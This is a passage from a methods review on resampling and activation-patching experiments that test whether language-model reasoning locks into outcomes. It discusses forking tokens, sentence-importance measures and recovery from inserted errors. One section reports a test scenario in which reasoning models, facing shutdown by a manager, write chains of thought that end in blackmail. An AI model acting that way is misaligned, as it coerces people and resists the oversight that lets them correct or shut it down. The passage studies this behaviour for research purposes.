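*Forking Paths* also multiplies each term in the first formula by the probability of the sampled continuation, and describes its histograms as weighted this way. This weight is correct in a sum over all possible continuations, but in a sum over samples it counts probability twice, because probable continuations are already sampled more often. Suppose that a branch has only two continuations, one with answer A and probability 0.8, the other with answer B and probability 0.2. About 24 of 30 samples will give A, so the plain average correctly puts A's share at 80%. With the extra weights, A gets $24 \times 0.8 = 19.2$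 and B gets $6 \times 0.2 = 1.2$, so A's share becomes 94%. Real continuations can run to hundreds of tokens and differ in probability by many orders of magnitude, so a single one could outweigh the other 29. A new experiment should use plain counts, as *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) does when it derives the sampling noise.

### One position worked by hand

All the numbers in this example are invented. The prompt asks for the capital of Myanmar, and the base text so far reads "The capital of Myanmar is". Three next tokens have a probability of at least 5%, and the program samples 30 continuations for each. (A real tokenizer would split "Naypyidaw" into several tokens.)

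| Next token $w$ | Probability | Rescaled, $\tilde p_w$ | Continuations ending with Naypyidaw | Share for Naypyidaw in $o_{t,w}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naypyidaw | 0.55 | 0.58 | 29 of 30 | 0.97 |
| the | 0.25 | 0.26 | 12 of 30 | 0.40 |
| Yangon | 0.15 | 0.16 | 2 of 30 | 0.07 |

The share of Naypyidaw in $o_t$ is $0.58 \times 0.97 + 0.26 \times 0.40 + 0.16 \times 0.07$, or 0.68. The greedy base text continues with "Naypyidaw", so at the next position the share is about 0.97 and the curve jumps by 29 percentage points. Swapping "Naypyidaw" for "Yangon" changes the share by 90 points. The jump is smaller because $o_t$ already averages over the alternatives.

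The example also lets us check the whole pipeline without extra sampling. The distributions $o_{t,w^*}$ and $o_{t+1}$ describe the same prefix, but the program estimates them from separate continuations. Apart from the small effect of the 5% cut-off, they should differ only by sampling noise. If they regularly differ by more, something is wrong with the labelling, the token boundaries or the sampling settings.

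It follows that the size of a jump has a ceiling:

$$o_{t+1} - o_t = (1-\tilde p_{w^*})\,\big(o_{t,w^*} - o_{t,\text{other}}\big),$$

where $o_{t,\text{other}}$ is the weighted average over the tokens that the base text did not take. In the example, this is $0.42 \times (0.97 - 0.28)$, which is again 0.29. A token that the model had a 95% chance of writing can therefore move the curve by at most 5 points. If an analysis reports a large fork at such a token, the likelier explanations are noise or a fork that really lies a token or two away.

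### Forks in GPT-3.5

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues applied the procedure to a version of GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with about 30 randomly chosen questions for most of them. Each base text took about a million sampled tokens and cost about two dollars.

To find forks automatically, they reduced each distribution to one number, its straight-line distance from the distribution at the start of the text. They then fitted the resulting curve with straight segments separated by jumps. A Bayesian program estimated how many jumps there were and where. They counted a text as forking if at least one jump was more than nine times as probable as none, and they call this ratio a Bayes factor. (Strictly, it is one only if both possibilities start out equally probable.)

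This distance can miss a change in the leading answer. If three answers are equally likely at the start, the distributions 60/20/20 and 20/60/20 are equally far from the starting distribution, so a shift from one to the other leaves the curve flat. The program also tended to find spurious jumps in texts where little changed. To counter this, the researchers tuned a noise setting by hand and added random noise to the curve, so the rates of forking depend partly on those choices.

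| Task | Texts with at least one fork | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (is the coin still heads up?) | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter (join the last letters of four names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice maths) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k (maths word problems) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze (write a story with one of two endings) | 7% | 0.27 |

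With 30 questions per task, the rates are rough. A rate of 27%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 44%.

The most striking case is a HotpotQA question whose correct answer is the actress Robin Tunney. She was the most likely single answer until token 34, where the outcome distribution collapsed to Mia Sara. That token was "Mia", the first word of the name the base text gave for the American actress born on June 19, 1972. (Mia Sara was born on June 19, 1967.) When the researchers replaced "Mia" with "Robin", the outcome distribution changed completely. The case also shows that greedy decoding can produce an answer that is less likely than another under sampling, because the most probable next token may not lead to the most probable answer.

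Other collapses come so late that they hardly count as early commitment. In a physics question from MMLU, the curve showed no settled answer until the text stated the result as "9.8", where the model had assigned 54% probability to the token "9" and 29% to "8". Many LastLetter texts also stayed uncertain until the final answer. The model is writing down its answer at these forks, which is enough to explain the lock-in that follows.

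Some forks occur at tokens that look unimportant. In a GSM8k problem about electricity use, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues found one after the words "weekly consumption". If the next token was an opening parenthesis, the most likely answer became \$3,528, and if it was "by", \$504. The first number is seven times the second, so the parenthesis may have led the model to multiply by the days of the week an extra time. Both answers were wrong. The correct one, 21, had been the most likely at the start but disappeared partway through.

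*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three similar cases in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It weakens an internal direction that favours frequent tokens and compares the greedy texts with and without the change. The texts first differ at a comma, a period or the word "The", and each unmodified text then omits part of the problem, such as the host of a birthday party. But the direction stays weakened after that token, which could also affect the later reasoning, and the paper presents the cases as illustrations. To isolate the token's effect, one would force only that token and sample many continuations from the unmodified model.

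*Forking Paths* found only a very slight positive correlation between a token's probability and the probability of a fork there, so forks don't seem to be simply the result of improbable tokens. This is compatible with the ceiling on jumps, because a token with a probability of 54%, like the "9" in the physics question, is likely but still leaves room for a large change.

The survival column gives the probability of generating the whole text without drawing a token that sharply changes the outcome. At each position, the hazard $h(t)$ is the total probability of the alternative tokens whose outcome distribution lies more than 0.6 from that of the base token. With two possible answers, a distance of 0.6 is a shift of 42 percentage points. The paper defines survival as $1 - \prod h(t)$, but the usual formula is $\prod (1 - h(t))$. For two hazards of 0.1, the paper's formula gives 0.99 and the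 usual one gives 0.81. The paper's formula is probably a misprint, because the reported survival curves fall along the text, as they would under the usual formula.

The CoinFlip row shows a bigger problem. The researchers conclude from the flat outcome curves that the model is certain of most of these answers from the start, yet the mean survival is only 0.20. Suppose that 99% of continuations end with "no". Since $o_t$ is an average over branches, a token with a probability of 5% cannot lower the share of "no" in its own branch below 80%. That change is far below the threshold, so the hazard should be zero. The double weighting may partly explain the low survival, because it makes the branch distributions much noisier, but this is a guess. The survival figures are therefore weaker evidence than individual forks such as the one at token 34.

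### Noise, spacing and the largest forks

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues saw jagged outcome curves for GPT-3.5 and described its uncertainty as "considerably more chaotic" than its confident final answers suggest. *Forking Fast* samples far more continuations, 200 per branch, on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, for a total of 1.77 billion tokens. It resamples at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes much longer reasoning. The curves become smooth almost everywhere, with a few sharp steps, so most of the jaggedness at 30 continuations comes from sampling noise. The study did not rerun GPT-3.5, but the same noise must affect any model.

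For one answer with share $o_{t,w}$ in each branch, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_w \tilde p_w^{\,2}\; o_{t,w}\,(1-o_{t,w}).$$

In the Myanmar example, this gives a standard error of 3.1 percentage points with 30 continuations per branch and 1.2 points with 200. The noise falls as $1/\sqrt{S}$, so halving it takes four times as many continuations. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues measured an exponent of $-0.49$ on the two questions they sampled 1,000 times per branch, close to the $-0.5$ that the formula predicts. Independent samples have to behave this way, so the match confirms that the pipeline works but is little evidence about language models, and the empirical finding is that the curves are smooth.

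Noise of this size easily produces false forks. If a text had 200 positions like the one in the example and its true curve were flat, the largest difference between neighbouring estimates would typically be about 13 points with 30 continuations per branch and about 5 points with 200 continuations per branch.

Resampling only every few tokens saves money but blurs the steps, because connecting two distant points with a straight line turns a step into a ramp. *Forking Fast* measures the error as the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions) from a reference curve made with 200 continuations at every position. Within ten tokens of a fork, the error with 30 continuations was 0.067 at a spacing of 4 tokens, 0.094 at 8 and 0.159 at 16. At wider spacings it stayed near 0.16, because the estimated curve had effectively missed the fork.

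The paper also offers a way to smooth noisy curves. The method first cuts the curve at likely forks, then pools the counts of neighbouring positions within each segment, giving nearer ones more weight. With 30 continuations at every token, smoothing improves the overall accuracy as much as sampling 7.3 times as many continuations would. When continuations are sampled only at every fourth token, the factor is 3.3.

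Smoothing loses its advantage at large forks, which matter most in a test for attractors. It helps near forks of at least 0.10 in total variation distance, but not near those of at least 0.15. At forks of at least 0.20, which occurred in 21 questions, it was slightly worse than the raw data. A plausible reason is that placing the cut one token too early or too late assigns that token to the wrong segment, which produces an error as large as the fork. The smoothed estimates' uncertainty ranges are also too narrow. On the two questions used for development, the nominal 90% intervals contained the observed values only 48% to 64% of the time.

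An autonomous AI agent called Silico did the research for *Forking Fast* and wrote the first draft, under human direction. *Forking Fast* reports its method's failures in unusual detail, but still claims in its discussion that the savings come without any loss of accuracy in identifying forks. The tests cover only multiple-choice questions and fairly short continuations. One of the "forks" shown for the DeepSeek model occurs where continuations stop producing an answer, so it may reflect the length limit or the labelling rule more than a decision about the question.

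A sensible design therefore starts with a coarse scan and then resamples densely wherever the two ends of a gap differ. Repeatedly halving the gap locates a single step within 16 tokens after sampling at four more positions. The coarse scan will miss changes that cancel out inside a gap. Once the position is known, the size of the fork should be measured with a fresh batch of continuations, because the positions found by a scan tend to be ones where noise has exaggerated the change.

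### What a token swap establishes

A difference between $o_{t,w}$ and $o_{t,w^*}$, beyond sampling noise, is a causal effect of the token. Both batches share the prompt, the text before position $t$, the model and the sampling rule, and the text determines the hidden states, so only the token can produce the difference. The effect depends on the alternative, since "Mia" may matter a great deal compared with "Robin" and very little compared with "actress". It also includes the effects of any later text that the new token makes likely. After "Mia Sara", the base text also included the false claim that she had appeared in the film in question. The swap does not separate the name's own effect on the final answer from the effect of that later claim.

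Even a very large effect leaves open whether anything holds the outcome in place. Let $q(s)$ again be the probability that a continuation of the prefix $s$ reaches a given outcome. By Bayes' rule, appending the token $w$ changes the odds as follows:

$$\frac{q(sw)}{1-q(sw)} = \frac{q(s)}{1-q(s)} \times \frac{p(w \mid s,\ \text{outcome reached})}{p(w \mid s,\ \text{outcome not reached})}.$$

In the Myanmar example, the odds of Naypyidaw before the draw are 2.08 to 1. The next token is "the" in 16% of the runs that end with Naypyidaw and 49% of the other runs. Drawing "the" therefore multiplies the odds by the ratio of these percentages, 0.32, which lowers them to 0.67 to 1, a probability of 40%, as in the table.

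This equation holds for every model that samples its text, with or without attractors. The size of a fork always reflects how much evidence the token gives about how the text will end. The two-topic model from the previous section has no restoring force, yet its first token moves the probability of topic A from 50% to either 90% or 10%. In a resampling study of that model, swapping the first token would therefore change the probability of topic A by 80 percentage points.

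Forks also leave open whether a model plans. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues suggest that forks at unexpected tokens could mean a model decides on the outcome as it writes, without a plan. But a model could also form a plan from the text and revise it when an unexpected token appears. Examining this requires looking at the model's hidden states. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Bigelow and colleagues used hidden states to predict and control a model's uncertainty while it reasoned.

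A more radical intervention stops the model from reading its own output. According to the abstract of an experiment by Irrgang, small bilingual character-level models switched between regimes a median of three times when they read their own output and zero times when they did not. Much of this follows from the design, since a model cannot build on characters it never receives. The result shows that feedback is necessary for text to influence its own continuation, which is the weakest of the four claims about attractors. The repeated switching is also poor evidence of lock-in, and the first 1,000 characters did not predict the regime, according to the abstract. The experiment gives little reason to expect basins in large models.

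### Likely alternatives and improbable tokens

*Forking Paths* deliberately leaves out improbable tokens. In its example, a story begins "Billy woke up in a", and continuing with "hotel" or "spaceship" leads to different stories. Forcing "coconut" would also change the story, but the model would almost never write that word. Likely alternatives show how the text could diverge in ordinary sampling, and they produce prefixes that resemble the model's ordinary output. They are also the only tokens that affect $o_t$ much.

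But likely alternatives cannot test whether a text resists disturbance after it has locked in. Since $o_t$ is an average over branches, a branch with probability $p$ can lower the leading outcome's share to no less than

$$1 - \frac{1-o_t}{p},$$

where $o_t$ stands for the current share of that outcome. With a share of 99%, a token with a probability of 5% leaves at least 80%, and a token with a probability of 20% leaves at least 95%. If no likely swap flips a locked-in text, this is a matter of arithmetic and would be equally true without an attractor. A real test has to force something that the model was unlikely to write, such as "Yangon" at a point where its probability is 0.1%. With $p = 0.001$, the formula sets no lower limit, so both resistance and a flip are possible.

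Improbable tokens create another problem because the model may react to the oddity of the text as well as its content. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues compare this with a person who says "hole" instead of "hotel". The person would probably correct the slip, while a language model might continue with a story about a hole. If the model does correct it, the text returns to its earlier outcome, but an attractor is only one possible reason. The model may have learned in training that people correct mistakes, or the prompt may still determine the answer.

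A control can partly separate the effect of a token's content from the effect of its improbability. At the same position, the experimenter forces in separate runs a token that favours the other outcome and a token that is about equally improbable but irrelevant to both outcomes. If "Yangon" switches half of the continuations to the other outcome and the irrelevant token switches almost none, the content matters. If both switch half, the improbable tokens probably just disrupted the generation. Longer forced passages are easier to make natural, because the experimenter can take them from other runs of the same prompt, and varying their length varies the size of the disturbance.

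In his loop experiments, Kaplanski separates three measurements that a single flip rate would mix. Raw switching is the share of disturbed runs that end in a different group of texts from their undisturbed partners. Net switching is raw switching minus the rate at which two undisturbed runs end in different groups, about 35% in his main setting. Persistent escape requires a visible jump after the injection that is still present at the last step.

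If the injected text stays in the context, even a persistent escape does not show that a second basin exists. The model conditions on that text at every later step, so the disturbance never ends. The inserted B tokens in the two-topic model have a lasting effect for the same reason.

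## Removing or corrupting a reasoning step

A forced token stays in the context and keeps influencing the text. An experimenter can instead delete part of the text and see whether the model writes it again. Of the experiments that use text alone, this comes closest to testing whether a system returns to its earlier state after a disturbance. Reasoning models suit this test because they write a long chain of thought, often more than a hundred sentences, before they answer.

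If a single edit leaves the model's answer unchanged, the result is ambiguous. When the experimenter deletes a plan, the plan may have been irrelevant, or the model may have written it again later. When the experimenter corrupts a step instead, the model may have ignored the error or noticed and corrected it.

### Three measures of a sentence's importance

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to measure how much one sentence in a chain of thought affects the answer. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, and ten competition problems that it solves 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought, averaging 144 sentences each.

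To measure a sentence's forced-answer importance, one interrupts the model before and after the sentence, appends a phrase that makes it state its final answer immediately, and compares the answers over 100 repetitions at each position. This measure can miss the importance of earlier sentences when an essential step always comes late. If the model can only answer correctly after step 80, its forced answers are wrong at every earlier position, so the plan that led to step 80 appears to have no effect.

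Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used a related measure, the answer logits at the end of each step. They found that reasoning typically shifts sharply to a stable, confident answer, often within a single step, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. This is a clear case of lock-in. It also means that deleting a step after the shift may have no effect simply because the answer is already in the text.

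Resampling importance lets the model finish its reasoning. One batch of continuations keeps sentence $S_i$. The other starts just before it, so the model writes a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two answer distributions are:

$$D_{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of answer $a$ without the original sentence and $q(a)$ its share with the sentence. The divergence is zero if the distributions agree, and it gives the size of a change but not its direction. (An answer that appears only after the removal makes the sum infinite, so one has to add a small count to every answer first.)

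The new sentence may mean the same as the old one. Counterfactual importance therefore uses only the continuations in which it differs:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\big],$$

where $A_{S_i}$ is the answer with the sentence and $A'_{S_i}$ the answer after resampling. A small separate model turns both sentences into vectors, and they count as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8. That is the median for all pairs of original and resampled sentences, so about half of the replacements count as different by construction, whatever they mean.

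The filter can greatly change the measured effect of a sentence. Suppose that 90% of continuations give the right answer with the original sentence and 30% do so after a different one, but that 80% of the replacements repeat the original. Without the filter, 78% of continuations after a replacement give the right answer, and the divergence is 0.06. With the filter, the divergence is 1.03. Bogdan and colleagues write that the unfiltered measure may overestimate sentences that the model tends to repeat, but in this calculation it understates their effect. They also warn that the filtered estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ from the original.

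The measures rank sentences differently. Importance measured by forced answers is highest for calculations. Counterfactual importance is higher for plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, than for calculations and recalled facts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern. One problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20, but the answer is 19 because the leading zero doesn't count. Expected accuracy falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal. Forced answers don't show this jump because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

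Bogdan and colleagues also measured how much a sentence changes the probability of a given later sentence, and suggested that some sentences "act as attractors for subsequent steps". In one problem, the remark that a difference seemed large raised the probability of a later recheck by 32 percentage points. This shows only that early text affects later text, the weakest of the four claims about attractors. They also excluded all sentences after the point where more than 98% of continuations agreed on the answer, so the study hardly covers the period after lock-in.

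### Removing an idea until it stays away

Counterfactual importance checks only the replacement sentence, but the deleted idea may still return later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore removes it repeatedly. The procedure resamples the text from the target sentence onward and searches the new text for the sentence most similar to the target. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it keeps the text before that sentence and resamples from there. It stops when nothing similar appears or after a maximum number of rounds. The number of removals needed is the idea's resilience.

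An invented run of the binary-digits problem shows the steps.

| Removal | Sentence removed | What the model writes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Five hex digits at four bits each make 20 bits." | Eight sentences later: "Each digit takes four bits, so that gives 20." |
| 2 | "Each digit takes four bits, so that gives 20." | Five sentences later: "So 5 × 4 = 20 bits." |
| 3 | "So 5 × 4 = 20 bits." | It converts the number to 419,430, finds that this needs 19 bits, and never mentions the shortcut again |

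The idea returned twice and had to be removed three times. Its resilience is therefore 3, because the main text of *Thought Branches* defines resilience as the number of interventions. The paper's pseudocode counts the returns instead, which would give 2.

Suppose that 80% of continuations answer "20" with the sentence in place, 70% after the first removal alone, and 10% once the idea is gone for good. The divergence is 0.03 for the single removal and 1.15 for the complete one. The second figure is what Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++ importance:

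$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\ \|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

The method's pseudocode resamples from the most similar sentence, which may not be the first one above the threshold. If a looser paraphrase comes earlier, it stays in the text even though the procedure counts the idea as removed. Anyone reusing the method can avoid this by removing the first match each time.

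The formula has a more serious problem, because it selects runs by what happens later in them. For example, a sentence such as "So I'll go with 20" may only announce a decision that the model has already made. Runs that never contain it mostly reached a different answer, so the sentence scores as highly important even if it has no effect. The counterfactual filter avoids this bias because it selects runs only by the sentence that replaces the original. Repeated removal can also avoid it if the experimenter follows every run to its end, replaces the idea each time it returns, and counts all the outcomes. Selecting only the runs in which the idea happens to be absent brings the bias back.

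Macar and colleagues applied their measures to a test scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that a manager will shut it down and that he is having an affair. They took 20 chains of thought from each of four reasoning models, all leading to blackmail, and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four removals, the lowest resilience of any category. Their counterfactual++ importance was 0.001 to 0.003, while plans scored higher. Sampling noise alone produces an average difference of about 0.01 between two batches of 100 continuations with two possible outcomes, unless nearly all runs end the same way. The effect of a single self-preservation statement is therefore indistinguishable from zero.

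The selection problem may have inflated the high scores for plans. A plan to threaten the manager nearly states the outcome, so runs without any such sentence will tend to be runs without blackmail. The result for self-preservation has independent support, because inserting self-preservation statements also barely changed the blackmail rate. Macar and colleagues present this result as a null finding about the written text and do not claim to have settled what drives the models internally.

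### Sampled and hand-written replacements

The source of the replacement text also matters. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns, a pause or similar thoughts, either written by hand or taken from other chains of thought. They compared these with sentences the model generated at the same position, keeping only those with the intended meaning. The hand-written and borrowed sentences mostly had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. The sentences the model generated had larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

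A judge read the 128 characters on either side of each insertion and decided whether the model ignored the insertion, only acknowledged it, or changed its plan. These immediate reactions differ less, and in mathematics the differences partly reverse.

| Setting | Hand-written, ignored | Hand-written, plan changed | Sampled, ignored | Sampled, plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 64.7% | 11.4% | 67.4% |
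| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 78.5% | 7.1% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | 9.2% | 64.7% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

A sampled sentence can also be more specific than a hand-written one, as well as more natural. "However, that's speculative" refers to a particular plan, while "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. Some of the sampled sentence's larger effect may come from this extra content. In a test for attractors, a text's resistance to a clumsy insertion is therefore weak evidence that it would resist a change the model could have made itself.

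### Early errors and recovery

Research on self-sustaining errors began with models that answered first and explained afterwards. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer in one step, such as whether 9,677 is prime. The models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. This answer was often wrong, and the models then invented support for it. GPT-4, for example, claimed that 9,677 is 13 × 745. When asked about such false claims in a separate session, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The correct reply was always some form of "no", so a general tendency to say no would raise these figures. Prompting the models to think step by step greatly reduced wrong answers.

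That study observed errors the models made themselves, so it could not show that the first error caused the later ones. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), which examined long factual answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, has the same limit. An unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor that rose from 1.28 to 2.85 with model size. Within answers that contained both kinds of claim, the factor rose from 1.08 to 1.71. Looking only at these mixed answers reduces the influence of topics the model doesn't know at all, but an answer can still move between better-known and less-known parts of a topic.

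In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted the errors deliberately. They took a reasoning model's own correct conclusion to a competition problem, deleted the sentences that stated the answer outright, and used the rest as the first step of a new chain of thought. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer in 94.8% of runs after the correct version and 28.5% after the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. The altered number had a large causal effect, but the comparison may exaggerate the harm, because the correct version may have helped the model. The inserted step was also nearly a complete solution, so the experiment tested more than a small early mistake.

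They then built a benchmark from faulty first steps written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, discarding any that this model or its 14-billion-parameter counterpart recovered from. Even on these 53 difficult cases, most of the eight models scored only 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower (about two to six questions) than when they saw the question alone. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the best model on the benchmark, solved 47.2% with or without the faulty step.

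Other experiments found both severe failures and nearly complete recovery. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted text at the start of a model's reasoning, such as a solution to a different problem or a wrong solution to the same one. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value. When the inserted text was short and irrelevant, the smallest DeepSeek-R1-Distill model did 1.3 times as well as the largest. The larger models recognised irrelevant passages almost perfectly when asked about them separately, much as GPT-4 had rejected its own false claims.

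In the failed runs, the text seems to get stuck. Yang and colleagues read 30 runs in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short irrelevant passage. In 28 of them, it carried on with the wrong problem. In 29, it reconsidered at least once, but only checked its work on that problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after wrong solutions, or after full-length solutions to a slightly different problem, raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points, but still to no more than about half its normal level.

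von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, instead disturbed chains of thought that the models had written themselves and that led to correct answers. At five points between 10% and 90% of the way through, they added a wrong step or a false fact, or replaced the current step with noise, a Wikipedia paragraph or the opening of an unrelated chain. They sampled eight continuations each time and counted a case as robust if at least five were correct. Most of the nine models were robust in nearly all cases, with weaker results for the smallest model and for early edits. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row, with room to reason between them.

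Differences in design probably explain much of the contrast. Yang and colleagues gave the model no work of its own to return to, and some of their passages were complete solutions. In the other experiment, the model's earlier correct steps remained in the context and every model had already solved every problem, so the prompt and the remaining text both favored a return to the right answer.

Recovery also involved more expressions of doubt and longer text. After most edits, the share of sentences expressing doubt rose above its baseline of about 15%, then fell back within about five sentences. This is a return to the undisturbed range, but any temporary reaction to odd text would produce the same pattern. QwQ-32B wrote 167% more text than in its original chain after a Wikipedia paragraph, and 16% more after a wrong step. Paraphrasing the whole chain so far reduced accuracy most consistently;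 it kept the content but removed expressions of doubt. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important part of recovery. However, a model can learn to correct mistakes in its text without its hidden states being drawn back to an attractor.

### When a returning idea would suggest an attractor

An idea can return repeatedly without any restoring force. Suppose the prompt gives each new sentence a 2% chance of expressing the idea, regardless of what the experimenter deleted. With 60 sentences left, the chance of at least one return is $1 - 0.98^{60}$, or 70%. With 20 left, it is 33%. If the chance of return stayed at 70% after every removal, eliminating the idea would take 3.3 removals on average. Ideas near the start of a chain are therefore more resilient because more text follows them, so comparisons between types of sentence should match their positions. Longer texts also produce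 more false matches. If an unrelated sentence exceeds the similarity threshold 1% of the time, a text of 144 sentences will contain at least one false match in 76% of runs.

To find out what brings an idea back, the experimenter can remove the cues in the prompt and the cues in the remaining text, separately and together. Macar and colleagues did part of this with multiple-choice questions whose prompts contained a hint, such as that a professor favoured answer B. They took reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it, placed its first few sentences after a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. Across 40 questions, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they transplanted more sentences. The text alone could carry the influence of a cue no longer in the prompt, and that influence built up as accumulating evidence would.

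For a deleted idea, the full comparison has four conditions. The return rates in this table are invented.

| | Remaining text kept | Related sentences also replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% | 50% |
| Prompt without the cue | 50% | 20% |

In odds, the rates are 4:1, 1:1, 1:1 and 1:4, so each cue multiplies the odds of a return by four whether or not the other is present. The 20% in the last cell is the base rate to compare with the rate in runs that never contained the idea. If it is clearly higher, the most likely reason is that the editing missed a cue, because the model has no access to a deleted sentence once it has recomputed its key-value cache from the edited text.

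A test for separate basins also needs runs from the same prompt that settled on different outcomes. In the email scenario, some runs might plan blackmail and others a professional appeal. The experimenter deletes the plan and a similar amount of supporting text from each run. If both kinds of run then drift toward blackmail, the prompt explains the return. If each returns to its own plan, the prompt alone cannot explain it. To apply the same design to errors, the experimenter inserts correct steps into wrong solutions as well as wrong steps into correct ones. Von Recum and colleagues started only from correct solutions, so their high recovery rates cannot show whether wrong solutions are equally hard to correct.

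Even if both kinds of run returned to their own plans, the remaining text could still explain the return. In the two-topic model, for example, a text with many A tokens continues with topic A after losing one of them. Replacing more of the text weakens this explanation, but it also removes the state whose stability is being tested. To separate the effect of the text from that of the hidden states, the experimenter has to change the hidden states while keeping the text unchanged.

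## Changing the hidden state during generation

With activation patching, an experimenter can change a model's hidden states partway through a text without changing the words already written. The continuations can show which information the model takes from the patched state and which it takes from the rest of the context. Interpreting them requires knowing exactly what the patch changed and how long the change lasted.

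### The procedure in order

1. **Donor and recipient.** Sample many runs from one prompt and pick two that end differently. In the running example, the prompt asks for the capital of Myanmar and lets the model think first. The recipient's text is heading for Yangon and the donor's for Naypyidaw. Because the prompt is the same, it cannot explain a difference between them.
2. **Position and step.** Pick comparable points in the two texts, such as the word "is" in "The capital is". The two runs have identical hidden states until their texts diverge, so the donor state has to come from after that point.
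3. **Layer.** Choose one layer, or repeat the whole experiment at several.
4. **Replacement.** Run the recipient up to the chosen point, overwrite its vector at the chosen layer with the donor's, and let the remaining layers process the new vector.
5. **Continuation.** Remove the hook, which is the piece of code that does the overwriting, and sample many continuations under the usual sampling rule.
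6. **Scoring.** Label each outcome and compare the flip rate with the base rate from the same prefix without a patch. Patches that should have no specific effect are also needed as controls.

The donor position can decide the result. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that hidden states from just before a model produces an answer steer other runs reliably, while states from after the answer are much weaker. In two runs of the same prompt, the states just before the texts first diverge would be the most useful, but they are identical. The donor therefore has to come from a later point where the model is about to state or use its answer again.

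In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) replaced most of the newest hidden state with its value from the previous step, at every step of generation. All ten models departed from their normal output within two tokens. A donor state from the wrong step is therefore a large disturbance even if it comes from the same run.

### What one patch changes

Suppose the model has 28 layers, the text so far has 40 tokens, and the patch replaces the newest hidden state after layer 20. Layers 21 to 28 process the donor's vector, which changes the probabilities of the next token. These eight layers also compute new keys and values for position 40 and store them in the cache, where all later tokens can attend to them.

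The patch alters only eight of the 1,120 key-value pairs in the cache, or 0.7%. The token at position 40 is still the one the recipient generated. Its keys and values in layers 1 to 20 and the entire cache for the 39 earlier positions are unchanged.

The patch can affect later positions in two ways. It may change which token the model draws next, which then influences everything after it, or later positions may attend to the altered keys and values. The second route works only above the patched layer. If the later tokens are the same in the patched and unpatched runs, their hidden states up to layer 20 are the same too. An experimenter who looked for a return at layer 15 would therefore find an exact return immediately, whether or not the model had attractors.

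A patch after the final layer can affect later text only through the sampled token, because no later layer computes keys and values from the patched state. It has the same effect as drawing one token from the donor's probabilities.

### How a patch can vanish

A generation program can store keys and values in a cache or run the whole text through the model again at every step. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) compared the two methods in six models and got the same 30 tokens from both under greedy decoding. So the choice appears not to matter if the experimenter tests the program only on undisturbed runs.

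When a state has been patched, it matters whether the program keeps the cache or recomputes the text. Recomputing without the hook restores the recipient's original state at position 40, along with the original keys and values, so the patch affects only the draw of a single token. The run may then go back to Yangon because the program has removed the disturbance. To avoid this, the experimenter can keep the cache or reapply the same replacement at position 40 whenever the program recomputes the text. Both methods give the same result up to rounding error.

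A patch meant to be applied once can also easily become permanent, because a hook that overwrites "the last position" acts on every new token until it is removed. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), an experiment on how models choose between equally valid numbers, avoids this by removing its hook once the model has processed the prompt.

A short test catches a vanished patch. Run the model with and without the patch, force the same next token in both runs, and compare the probabilities for the token after that. If they agree to within rounding error, nothing of the patch remains. (For a patch after the final layer, this is the correct result.)

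### Going back without a restoring force

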